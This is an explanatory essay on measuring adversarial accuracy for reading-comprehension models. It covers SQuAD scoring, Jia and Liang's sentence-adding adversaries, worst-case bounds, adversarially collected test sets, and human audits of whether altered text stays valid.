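# Adversarial accuracy in reading comprehension, and why a low test error overstates understanding

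## How reading comprehension is tested and scored

In a reading comprehension test, a computer is given a text and answers questions about it. Researchers usually score a model by its standard accuracy, its average score on questions not used in its training. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, proposed a second score, adversarial accuracy, which is measured after a procedure alters each test example in a way that should leave the right answer unchanged for a human reader. The models of 2017 had far lower adversarial accuracy than standard accuracy. Whether they failed to understand what they read depends largely on what the standard test measures.

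### A passage, a question and a span

Most of the early research on this uses a single dataset, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*), released by Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016). It holds 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The researchers drew the articles at random from the 10,000 with the highest PageRank, a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page, and discarded paragraphs shorter than 500 characters. They then paid crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online) to write up to five questions on each remaining paragraph and highlight the answers in the text.

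Every answer in SQuAD is therefore a span, an unbroken stretch of words from the passage. A model picks the first and last words of the span and doesn't have to compose anything. It still has many options, since a paragraph of 120 words contains 7,260 spans.

One example comes from the article on Super Bowl 50. According to the passage, Peyton Manning, at 39, is the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, and the previous record belonged to John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII with the Broncos at 38. The question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer is the span "John Elway". The passage, question and correct answer form one example, which researchers write as (p, q, a).

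Rajpurkar and colleagues tried to make the questions hard to answer by string matching. They told the workers to use their own words and disabled copy and paste on the paragraph. When they labelled 192 questions by hand, 64% had a different sentence structure from the sentence containing the answer, and 33% required recognising a synonym. Only about 14% required combining several sentences, so for the large majority the evidence is in one sentence.

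### Exact match and F1

Suppose a model answers the Super Bowl question with "quarterback John Elway". A human grader would accept that, but a program that grades ten thousand answers needs a rule, and SQuAD has two.

Exact match gives 1 if the prediction is identical to the correct answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the predicted words that belong to the correct answer, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that turn up in the prediction:

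$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the prediction is "quarterback John Elway", precision is 2/3 because two of the three predicted words are in the correct answer. Recall is 1 because the prediction contains both words of the correct answer. F1 is (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8, while exact match is 0. Both scores ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

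F1 is more forgiving than exact match, and most papers report it first. Because it treats an answer as a bag of words, it measures overlap with the correct answer, not whether the prediction is true. The prediction "John Smith" would score 0.5 if the correct answer were "John" followed by a different surname.

People also disagree about where an answer ends, so at least two more workers answered each question intended for testing, and a prediction gets its best F1 against any of the accepted answers. The extra answers are also used to calculate a human score. Rajpurkar (2017), in *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, describes the method, which treats one worker's answer as a model's prediction and grades it against the others. The human score on the test set is 82.3% exact match and 91.2% F1. In the first release of the data, where the same method gave a somewhat lower human score,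 most mismatches concerned inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". So people probably lose the nine F1 points largely because they include or leave out such words, not because they misunderstand nine questions in every hundred.

### Standard accuracy and test error

Standard accuracy is the average of these scores over a test set. In the notation of Jia and Liang,

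$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v((p,q,a), f)$$

Here f is the model, which takes a passage p and a question q and returns an answer f(p, q). D is the test set, and |D| is the number of examples in it. The term v((p, q, a), f) is the model's score on one example, which for Jia and Liang is the F1 between the correct answer a and the model's answer. The formula averages these scores over the test set, so a model that scores 1, 0.8 and 0 on three questions has a standard accuracy of 0.6.

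Test error is one minus accuracy, so it is 0.4 in the toy case. A low error, like a high accuracy, may overstate how well a model understands. When the score is F1, which gives partial credit, an error of 15% can come from a model that is completely wrong on 15% of the questions or from one that is slightly off on many more.

### What a held-out score estimates

"Held-out" test examples are ones the model never trained on. Rajpurkar and colleagues split SQuAD by article, with 80% of the articles for training, 10% for development (checking a model while building it) and 10% for the final test. The test questions are therefore about articles that are not in the training set. Stanford has published the development questions but keeps the test questions private, so anyone who wants an official score has to submit the model for Stanford to run.

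A reading comprehension test is meant to show how a model would do on questions nobody has written yet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes the test score as an estimate of the model's expected error, which is the average error it would make on an unlimited supply of new examples from the same source. The paper gives three conditions for the estimate to hold. The test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them.

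SQuAD meets these conditions fairly well. Hiding the test set protects the independence of data and model, although researchers who see each other's scores on the leaderboard can still drift towards methods that happen to work on those particular questions. The test set has plenty of questions (9,533), but they come from only 46 articles, about two hundred per article, so they are not really independent draws. These problems don't seem to matter much, since Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, collected new questions on other Wikipedia articles and found that F1 scores changed by only about 1.5 points on average. The SQuAD score is therefore a sound estimate of success on more questions of the same kind.

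The test score estimates only how accurately the model would answer new questions drawn from the same source. As Freiesleben and Zezulka stress, inferring more from it, for example that the model would do as well on other kinds of text or that it can do "reading comprehension" in general, requires further assumptions that have to be argued for separately. One such assumption is that answering the questions requires comprehension. The score doesn't show whether this is true, because it records only whether each answer was right, not how the model arrived at it. Holding out the test questions exposes a model that has memorised its training questions, but not one that has picked up some regularity in how crowdworkers write questions, because the test set contains the same regularity.

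### Shortcuts

A regularity of this sort can serve as a shortcut, a cue that picks out the right answer on most test examples without the reading that the test's makers want to measure. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, described one for SQuAD and similar datasets, which is to find spans of the type that the question calls for (a date for "when", a person for "who") and prefer one with many of the question's words nearby.

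This shortcut works on the Super Bowl question. The question asks for a person, and the passage names Peyton Manning and John Elway. The words "Super Bowl" are near both names, but "XXXIII" and "38" are near only Elway's, so the answer is John Elway. A person reading the passage properly would also have to infer that Elway was a quarterback, because the sentence about him doesn't say so. The evidence is that he held the record for oldest quarterback, which Manning then broke. The shortcut gives the right answer without this inference.

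Weissenborn and colleagues give the example of a question about when building activity took place on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage first mentions building activity on palaces and churches in general, and a later sentence lists three buildings with their dates. The later sentence is enough to answer the question, because the answer is a date and it stands right next to the church's name, although the question seems to require combining both sentences.

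A baseline by Rajpurkar and colleagues that picks answers by word overlap alone scored only about 20 F1. Weissenborn and colleagues built a simple model that follows their two-part rule closely and ignores word order, and it reached 56.2 F1 on the development set. They also built FastQA, a small network that reads the words in order and receives a signal for each passage word indicating whether it or something similar appears in the question. FastQA can learn more than the rule. It scored 77.1 F1 on the test set at the end of 2016, when the best single model on the leaderboard had 77.9.

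Weissenborn and colleagues then checked a sample of FastQA's answers by hand. The rule would account for 44 of 50 correct answers, but this is limited evidence that FastQA relied on it, since a careful reader would have given the same 44 answers. The mistakes are stronger evidence, because applying the rule alone would produce about 35 of the 55 they examined. For instance, when asked which religion the Yuan dynasty discouraged in order to support Buddhism, FastQA picked "Tibetan", from a phrase about Tibetan Buddhism, when the answer was Taoism. A system that had understood the sentence probably would not make that error. Weissenborn and colleagues believe that other models of the time mostly learned the same rule, because their scores were similar, but they inspected only their own model.

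### The models

The networks of 2016 and 2017 learned the task from SQuAD alone, starting at most with ready-made word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. BiDAF, described in *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016), weights the words of the passage by their relevance to the question, and vice versa. Match-LSTM goes through the passage in order, comparing each word with the question. Both networks assign probabilities to possible answers and return the most likely one. Researchers often run several trained copies together as an "ensemble", which raised BiDAF's test score from 77.3 to 81.5 F1.

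Google entered BERT, a pretrained encoder, on the leaderboard in October 2018. BERT first trains on a large amount of general text by predicting hidden words, then on SQuAD in a second stage called fine-tuning. It still answers by marking a span. An ensemble of BERT models scored 93.2 F1, two points above the human figure. DeBERTa is a later encoder based on BERT.

Language models like those behind chat assistants write their answers word by word and are not tied to the passage's wording, so F1 suits them badly. "The quarterback was John Elway" is a good answer, but its precision is 2/4 and its F1 only 0.67. The models' training text may also include the Wikipedia article the passage comes from.

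### The position in mid-2017

Rajpurkar and colleagues released SQuAD in June 2016. Their best model, a logistic regression that weighted some 180 million hand-designed features, scored 51.0 F1, and they expected the remaining gap to human performance to become harder to close. About a year later, according to Jia and Liang, the best system scored 84.7 F1 and human readers scored 91.2, a gap of 6.5 points.

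## The adversary as a function, and the score it defines

Jia and Liang doubted that the best system understood text nearly as well as people do, despite its high score, so they altered the test examples to check. The idea of altering examples came from research on images.

### Altered images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it so slightly that people hardly notice. For each image, they used an optimisation procedure to look for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. On handwritten digits, the classifiers got none of the resulting images right. When the researchers instead added so much random noise that people could hardly read the digits, accuracy was still 51%. A model's accuracy under random changes is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy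 under the worst ones.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described a method that needed less computation. It shifts every pixel up or down by the same amount, whichever increases the classifier's error. They also reported the error rate on altered images as a result in its own right. One kind of network misclassified 0.94% of ordinary test digits and 89.4% of altered ones, although people can read the altered digits easily. In the terms used for reading comprehension, its standard accuracy was about 99% and its adversarial accuracy about 11%. They took such results to suggest that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts".

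A small change to an image is easy to define. An image is a list of numbers, and the size of a change is the distance between the original list and the altered one, a definition that *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses. A tiny change of this kind can't turn a picture of a panda into a picture of something else. Text has no equivalent of invisible noise, since changing one word can change what a sentence means. For reading comprehension, the definition of an adversary therefore has to require separately that the stated answer is still correct.

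### The definition

Jia and Liang define an adversary as a function A that takes an example (p, q, a), and optionally the model f, and returns a new example (p′, q′, a′). The word "adversary" doesn't imply that anyone is attacking the model. A may be a short program, or a program whose output crowdworkers then edit. The adversarial accuracy of f with respect to A is

$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v(A(p,q,a,f), f)$$

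This formula differs from the one for standard accuracy only in that v now scores the model's answer to the altered example. The sum still runs over the test set D, so each altered example can be compared with its original.

One of Jia and Liang's adversaries adds a sentence to the passage and leaves the question and answer unchanged. For a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the added sentence says that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. The correct answer is still John Elway, but an ensemble of BiDAF models changes its answer from "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean", so its score on this example drops from 1 to 0.

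Jia and Liang require the altered example to be valid, meaning that a human would judge a′ to be the correct answer to q′ given p′. Otherwise, an adversary could replace the correct answer with a wrong one and reduce any good model's score to zero. They also require the example to differ from the original only in a limited, specified way, so that the adversary can't return an unrelated and much harder question. Both requirements have hard cases.

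A model is robustly correct on an example if it answers correctly even after the adversary alters the example. Jia and Liang describe adversarial accuracy as the fraction of the test distribution on which the model is robustly correct. This description is exact only if every answer scores 0 or 1, and F1 scores can fall in between.

### A toy calculation

Suppose a test has four questions and the model answers the first three correctly. Each question has three altered versions, all valid and close to the original. The table gives the model's score on each version.

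| Question | Unaltered | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Average of versions | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

Standard accuracy is 75%. If the adversary picks one of the three versions at random, adversarial accuracy is 50% on average, though a single run can give anything from 25% to 75%. If the adversary returns the version on which the model does worst, adversarial accuracy is 25%.

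The gap is 25 points with one adversary and 50 points with the other, for the same model, questions and altered texts. Adversarial accuracy is relative to an adversary, so a figure means little unless one knows which adversary produced it and how it chose among the altered texts. The definition even allows an adversary that returns every example unchanged, which makes the gap zero for every model.

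### Adversaries that consult the model

The random adversary in the toy case is model-independent because it doesn't use the model. It can produce a single altered test to run on all models, so their scores are easy to compare. The worst-version adversary is model-dependent because it has to try the candidates on the model before choosing one, so it produces a different test for each model.

Jia and Liang used both kinds. One of their adversaries adds a sentence picked at random from those that crowdworkers have approved. Another tries each approved sentence on the model and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. A third builds a string of words by trial and error, and needs the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. The image methods need still more access, since they use the network's gradients, which show how its error responds to a small change in each pixel.

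How well a model-dependent adversary's saved output works against a different model depends on the adversary. Jia and Liang's approved sentences transferred well. The BiDAF ensemble scored 34 F1 on sentences chosen by testing them on that ensemble, and between 37 and 39 on sentences chosen using three other models. The strings of words transferred much less well. The ensemble scored only 2.7 F1 on strings found by searching against it, but between 46 and 61 on strings found by searching against the other three. A published file of "adversarial examples" may therefore be much harder for the model used to create it than for any other.

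### Why the score is an upper bound

Let S(p, q, a) be the set of all valid and close alterations of an example that the rules permit. An ideal adversary would always return the member of this set on which the model does worst, and the model's accuracy would then be

$$\mathrm{Worst}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} \ \min_{e \in S(p,q,a)} v(e, f)$$

For text, nobody can compute this in practice, because there are far too many sentences that one could add to a passage. A real adversary tries a few of them. But if everything it returns belongs to S, the model's score on each altered example is at least the minimum over S, and the same holds for the averages:

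$$\mathrm{Worst}(f) \le \mathrm{Adv}(f)$$

Adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the worst permitted alteration. In the toy case, the model might get wrong a fourth version of question 1 that nobody tried. The measured score would still be 25%, but the true worst case would be 0%. The bound is guaranteed only if the adversary always returns valid examples. If some are invalid, the model may lose points for right answers, and its score can fall below the true worst case.

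Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, showed how loose the bound can be. They measured error instead of accuracy, which makes the measured figure a lower bound, and they called the gap between it and the true value the model's "obscurity" to the adversary. A model can score well because few damaging alterations exist, or because many exist and the adversary fails to find them.

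Uesato and colleagues tested this on defences, which are methods for making image classifiers robust. One defence, which had won a competition, uses a second network to clean up each image before the classifier processes it. It kept accuracy at 75% on images that an adversary had altered to fool the classifier alone. When Uesato and colleagues altered images to fool both networks together, accuracy fell to 0%. With another defence, which resizes and pads images at random, accuracy fell from 36% to 1% under a stronger adversary.

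At least one good score held up under a quite different kind of search. A network trained on altered images had an accuracy of 47%, and the second search fooled it on only 0.2% of the images where the first had failed. But Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect".

A low score is therefore stronger evidence of failure than a high score is of robustness. If the altered examples are valid and close to the originals, a low adversarial accuracy establishes that the model fails on many texts very similar to the test passages. A high one shows robustness only to the extent that the adversary would have found any failures that existed. An adversary that tries a handful of sentences per question, all built the same way, gives little assurance of this.

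### More candidates, and the original

Giving a worst-case adversary more candidates can lower the score but never raise it, because the minimum of a set can't go up when the set grows. In the toy case, the score is 50% when the adversary has only version 1 and 25% when it has versions 1 and 2. Adding version 3 makes no difference. An adversary that chooses at random can raise the score when it gets more candidates. Against it, the model's average score falls from 50% to 37.5% when version 2 is added, then returns to 50% when version 3 is added, because version 3 is easy.

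A worst-case score thus depends on the number of tries as well as the quality of the model. A model that is right on 90% of altered versions, with independent errors, would be right on all five versions of a question only 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59%. Someone who saw only the 59% might think the model much more fragile than it is. Jia and Liang point out that the same effect applies to human readers, since anyone makes an occasional mistake.

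Adversarial accuracy can exceed standard accuracy because the formula uses only the answer to the altered example. A model that answers the original incorrectly still gets full credit if it answers the altered version correctly. If the toy model had answered every altered version correctly, its adversarial accuracy would be 100% and its standard accuracy still 75%. Adversarial accuracy can't exceed standard accuracy when a worst-case adversary has the original among its candidates, because the worst score is then never higher than the original one.

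Jia and Liang's sentence-adding adversaries return the original example only when the crowdworkers approved no sentence for it, so their scores have no such guarantee. This hardly matters in practice, given how far the scores fell. The fallback makes these adversaries milder, because an example they can't alter keeps its standard score. If the toy adversary had no versions of question 2, the worst-version accuracy would be 50% instead of 25%.

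### Attack success rate

Many papers report an attack success rate instead. For a classifier this is the share of examples the model originally got right that it gets wrong after the adversary has altered them. The toy model was right on three questions, and the worst-version adversary makes it fail on two of them, so the rate is 67%. If answers are simply right or wrong, and the adversary leaves alone the examples that the model already gets wrong, then

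$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(f) - \mathrm{Adv}(f)}{\mathrm{Acc}(f)} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Adv}(f)}{\mathrm{Acc}(f)}$$

*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports a test in which the attack skipped 55 emails that the classifier already got wrong, succeeded on 25 and failed on 418. Standard accuracy was 443 out of 498, or 88.96%, and accuracy under attack was 418 out of 498, or 83.94%. The attack succeeded on 25 of the 443 emails the classifier had originally gotten right, a success rate of 5.64%, matching the formula.

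The rate alone doesn't show the model's original accuracy. A model that falls from 80% to 40% and one that falls from 40% to 20% both have a rate of 50%, but the gap is 40 points for the first and 20 for the second. In reading comprehension, calculating the rate also requires a cutoff below which an answer counts as wrong, because F1 gives partial credit.

In work on chat assistants, the term instead means the fraction of attempts that succeed in drawing out undesirable behaviour, such as help with a harmful request. That fraction isn't calculated from a standard accuracy, so it can't be converted to an adversarial accuracy. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of such rates don't support their conclusions, because the rates estimate different quantities. For example, one rate may count a single attempt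 per request and another the best of many. They liken this to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. The same problem affects adversarial accuracy. The toy model's 50% and 25% both describe the same model, so the difference between them can't show that one model is more robust than another.

### Test sets made of failures

The word "adversarial" also describes test sets that people write to make a model fail. For *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write questions about SQuAD passages while a model answered them. A question went into the dataset only if the model's answer had an F1 of 40% or less against the worker's. Otherwise the worker tried again. The researchers did this separately with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT.

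Each model's exact-match score was 0 on the questions written against it, because the procedure had removed every question it got right. When the researchers retrained the three models on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples, the models scored between about 11% and 20%. Evidently, the original models had missed some of the questions only because of chance differences in training.

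*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used a similar method for a related task, deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. The first model, a version of BERT, got every example in the first test set wrong because the set was designed to include only examples that had fooled it. But other people confirmed that the model was wrong on only about 18% of all the examples workers wrote in that round.

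Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, explains why a score on such a set is a poor measure of ability. If a model makes any errors at all, someone can collect them into a test on which it will score zero. Models similar enough to it will also do badly, however capable they are. Bowman extends the argument to people. Annotators often disagree because a question calls for a judgement, so even a perfectly careful reader will sometimes differ from the majority. That reader would score 0% on a test made up of only those cases.

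Such tests can also distort comparisons between models. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that a new model can rank first merely by making different errors from the model the test was built against, rather than fewer, because the test doesn't contain the questions that would reveal the new errors. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found signs of a similar problem with a method that removes examples from an existing test if simple classifiers built on a chosen model easily get them right. They tried 18 models as the filter, and the ranking of the tested models changed with the choice. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed.

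The toy case shows how this differs from adversarial accuracy. The model gets six of the twelve altered questions right and six wrong. It would score 0% on a test set made of the six it gets wrong. Its adversarial accuracy is 25% even with the worst-version adversary, because the score includes question 1, and the model answers every version of that question correctly.

Altering a fixed sample avoids part of Bowman's problem. Jia and Liang drew 1,000 SQuAD examples at random, and all of them count in the average, including those on which the adversary fails. A few errors can't bring the score to zero, since the adversary would have to find, for every example, a permitted alteration that makes the model answer incorrectly.

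A worst-case adversary selects for failure within each example. With enough candidate alterations, it could bring almost any imperfect model's score close to zero, and it would probably favour versions on which careful people disagree. Strict limits on the permitted alterations reduce this risk, and testing human readers on the altered examples helps reveal it. An adversary that picks at random doesn't select for failure, although its designers may have chosen the type of alteration because they expected existing models to handle it badly.

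When researchers collect failures, how often the writers succeed is informative. Bartolo and colleagues found that workers beat BiDAF 59% of the time, BERT 47% and RoBERTa 44%. Nie and colleagues reported that the share of confirmed errors fell from 18% to 8% when they used a stronger set of models in the second round. These rates, like adversarial accuracy, take the model's successes into account. Bowman and Dahl suggest building on this with competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in different systems.

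### New text, and generative adversarial networks

Adversarial accuracy also differs from accuracy on a new source of text. To measure the latter, researchers collect new passages and questions, as Miller and colleagues did, without altering them or selecting the ones a model fails on. The result estimates how well the model would do on more text from that source. Adversarial accuracy doesn't estimate performance on any natural source, because newspapers and encyclopedias don't end every passage with a misleading sentence. Jia and Liang see this as an advantage, because altering existing examples can test for things that rarely occur in the original test set, without the expense of collecting a new one.

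Generative adversarial networks share little with adversarial accuracy except the name. They pair a generator, which produces imitations of real data such as pictures of faces, with a discriminator, which tries to tell the imitations from the real data. The two networks train against each other, usually to produce a good generator. Jia and Liang's method instead evaluates a model that has to answer a question, not detect whether someone has tampered with the passage.

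An early proposal to evaluate language models with an adversary was closer to these networks. Smith (2012), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language*, imagined one program that alters a real sentence and another that receives both versions in random order and has to pick out the fake. The score is the share of fakes the second program identifies. Smith suggested that the first program could choose the most probable sentence within a fixed number of changes from the original, which is a closeness requirement. He also recognised that the score depends on the first program. If it copies the sentence, the second program can't do better than 50%, and if it produces gibberish, almost any program can do well.

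## What makes an alteration fair: validity and closeness

A drop in adversarial accuracy counts against a model only if the altered examples are valid and close to the originals. If an adversary adds "Jeff Dean was the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII" to the passage about Manning and Elway, the example is no longer valid, and a model that picks Jeff Dean scores 0 even though the text supports that answer. If the altered examples are valid but not close to the originals, the marking is fair, but the altered set is a different test.

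### Compatible sentences

The human judge checks whether a′ is correct given p′, so validity depends on the passage rather than on real-world facts. Some of the sentences that Jia and Liang added are absurd, such as one in which the Alaskan Archipelago consists almost entirely of hamsters, but the alteration is still valid as long as the question is about something else. An adversary may also rewrite a passage to contradict well-known facts, and the correct answer is then the one given in the new passage.

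When an adversary only adds a sentence, the alteration is valid if the sentence is what Jia and Liang call compatible, meaning it doesn't contradict the correct answer. Their sentence about Jeff Dean's jersey number in Champ Bowl XXXIV is compatible because a reader can believe it and still believe that Elway was the 38-year-old in Super Bowl XXXIII. A good distractor is compatible and also resembles an answer to the question.

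Jia and Liang's main adversary generates its added sentences by changing words in the question, on the assumption that a changed question has a different answer. The assumption fails if the new word means the same as the old one. In one case the program replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", so the added sentence still answered the original question, with a made-up answer that contradicted the correct one. Such errors are hard to avoid because the program replaces names with words that occur in similar contexts, and synonyms also occur in similar contexts. The crowdworkers whose job was to reject incompatible sentences missed this one.

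Jia and Liang checked 100 randomly chosen failures of the BiDAF ensemble by hand and found only one where the added sentence was incompatible with the correct answer. With a sample of 100, the true share could still be 4% or 5%, but even that would explain only a small part of the drop in score they measured. Human readers also did nearly as well with a randomly chosen added sentence as without one.

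### What a few invalid examples do to the score

A small share of invalid examples can matter much more with a different adversary or a better model. Suppose 5% of the sentences an adversary might add are incompatible, and a perfect reader is marked wrong whenever one is added. The reader scores 95% against an adversary that adds one sentence at random, but only about 77% against one that tries five and keeps the most damaging, because searching for failures also finds the invalid examples.

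As a model improves, a larger share of its recorded failures is spurious. Suppose 20 of 1,000 altered examples are invalid, and every model loses the point on those 20. A weak model that also fails on 480 valid examples has 500 recorded failures, of which 4% are spurious. A strong model that also fails on 20 valid examples has 40, of which half are spurious. A validity check that was good enough for the models of 2017 may therefore be too lax for later ones.

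Invalid examples can also give a model undeserved credit. If a supposed rewording changes the meaning of a question but the answer key stays the same, a model is marked wrong for answering the new question correctly and right for repeating the original answer.

### Meaningless text and disagreement

One of Jia and Liang's adversaries adds strings of words with no grammar or meaning. These strings can hardly contradict the correct answer, and Jia and Liang found no contradiction in 100 failures they checked. The altered passage hardly reads as natural text, though. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, distinguish four constraints that people place on altered text: it should keep its meaning, be grammatical, overlap with the original and not look tampered with. Which of these matter depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to slip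 a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar. In a reading test, a passage can look tampered with and still have one clear answer, so the meaningless strings count as valid. Their validity does not establish how much a model's confusion over them reveals about its reading.

Questions on which careful readers disagree are a harder case, because "a human would judge" doesn't specify which human. In practice researchers take a vote. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a collection of altered examples from several language tasks, had five people label each example and kept it only if at least four agreed on an answer that matched the original one. One of the tasks, which uses questions from SQuAD, is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Agreement between the labellers on that task averaged 0.11 before this filtering and still only 0.44 after it, on a scale where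 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Before filtering, people evidently had little idea what the right answer to many of the altered examples was, so a model's "errors" on them would have meant little.

### Audits of altered text

Most audits of text adversaries deal with classification, such as labelling a film review positive or negative. The usual adversary replaces words with supposed synonyms until the classifier's label changes. Morris and colleagues examined two well-known programs of this kind, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. In one case TextFooler changed the praise "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" and counted the classifier's switch to a negative label as a mistake.

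Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). The changes introduced grammatical errors in 38% of cases. The researchers then tightened TextFooler's limits on how much a new word or sentence could differ from the original, until people on average roughly agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Most of the apparent fragility therefore depended on changes that the researchers no longer allowed. Because strict limits also exclude some good alterations, these figures don't show what share of the earlier successes were valid.

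Loose standards can also distort comparisons between adversaries. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than GeneticAttack because it accepted worse substitutions. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack's did slightly better, with 95% against 91% under the loose limits and 12% against 11% under the strict ones.

A larger study found somewhat different results. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) had 378 people read reviews altered by nine programs. The readers gave 72% of the altered reviews the original label. They gave 89% of the unaltered reviews the label in the dataset, so the alterations account for about 17 points of the 28-point shortfall. Agreement varied widely between programs. With two of them, readers matched the original label only 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.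 With four others, including TextFooler, they matched it at least 84% of the time, a rate not significantly worse than for unaltered text.

The two studies seem to disagree about TextFooler because they measured different things. Morris and colleagues asked whether the meaning was the same, while Dyrmishi and colleagues asked whether the review was positive or negative. A review can change its meaning in many ways and stay positive. For reading comprehension, validity is closer to the second measure, since it requires only that the stated answer is still right, so changing a sentence that has no bearing on the question does no harm. However, a review can stay positive after a lot of clumsy editing, whereas the answer to a question about a date or a name may depend on a single word.

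Automatic checks don't reliably catch bad substitutions. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) attributes part of the problem to synonym lists that ignore a word's sense in the sentence, and finds that the usual similarity scores let many invalid words through. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry in a contest to fool text classifiers, reports that only 11% of its altered examples kept their meaning when people checked them. One changed "professional athlete" to "professional maid". Substitutions made by people are often invalid too. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that when volunteers tried to fool a sentiment classifier by swapping words, independent readers found that only 58% of their successful attempts kept the intended sentiment. Alterations taken from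 real Wikipedia edits did better, with 86% of 210 damaging ones judged valid in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025).

Validity is still a problem in tests of language models. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied 36 types of alteration to examples from four tasks, including questions from a later version of SQuAD, and tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 on them. People checked 967 of the recorded failures and found that 62% were real. The sample weighted every combination of model, task and alteration equally, so the share among all failures may differ. Bad alterations were the most common cause of false alarms. One changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", which many people would struggle to read.

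Repeating a test doesn't expose bad alterations, because the fault is in the text and is present on every run. The researchers ran the failing examples ten times in all. Of the failures caused by a bad alteration, 46% recurred every time, compared with 21% of the genuine failures.

### Distance in pixels and distance in text

Jia and Liang say only that the altered example should be "somehow 'close'" to the original. This closeness helps identify why a model fails. If a model answers the original correctly, it can evidently handle the topic, the vocabulary and the type of answer. If it then fails on an altered example that shares all of these, the alteration is the likely cause. The more the two examples differ, the more other explanations there are for the failure.

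For images, a small distance in pixels ensures that an alteration is both close to the original and valid. Text has no such measure, because the number of edits doesn't reliably show whether the meaning has changed. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters only one word but changes the meaning. Misspelling "compare" and "summer's" with dollar signs and digits alters many characters, but a reader can still recover the line.

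Researchers have used several notions of closeness, and some conflict. *Adversarial GLUE* discards an example if a word-swapping program has changed more than 15% of its words. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) discard a rewording if it shares 80% or more of its words with the original. A ten-word question with one word replaced would pass the first rule but fail the second. Faghih and colleagues want the words to differ and the meaning to stay the same, so they judge closeness by meaning alone.

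Jia and Liang keep the whole original passage and add a sentence. The Jeff Dean sentence adds 11 words to a 66-word passage, or about 17%, which would break the 15% limit if that limit applied to added sentences. The example is still close because everything the reader needed before is there, in the same order.

### Oversensitivity and overstability

Jia and Liang call a model oversensitive if it reacts to a change that makes no difference, as when invisible noise changes an image classifier's label. They call the opposite fault overstability, where a model fails to react to a change that matters. In their example, one sentence states that Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880, and another that Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881. The sentences share most of their words, but only the first answers the question of which city Tesla moved to in 1880. An overstable model treats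 the two alike and is as likely to take "Chicago" from the sentence about Tadakatsu.

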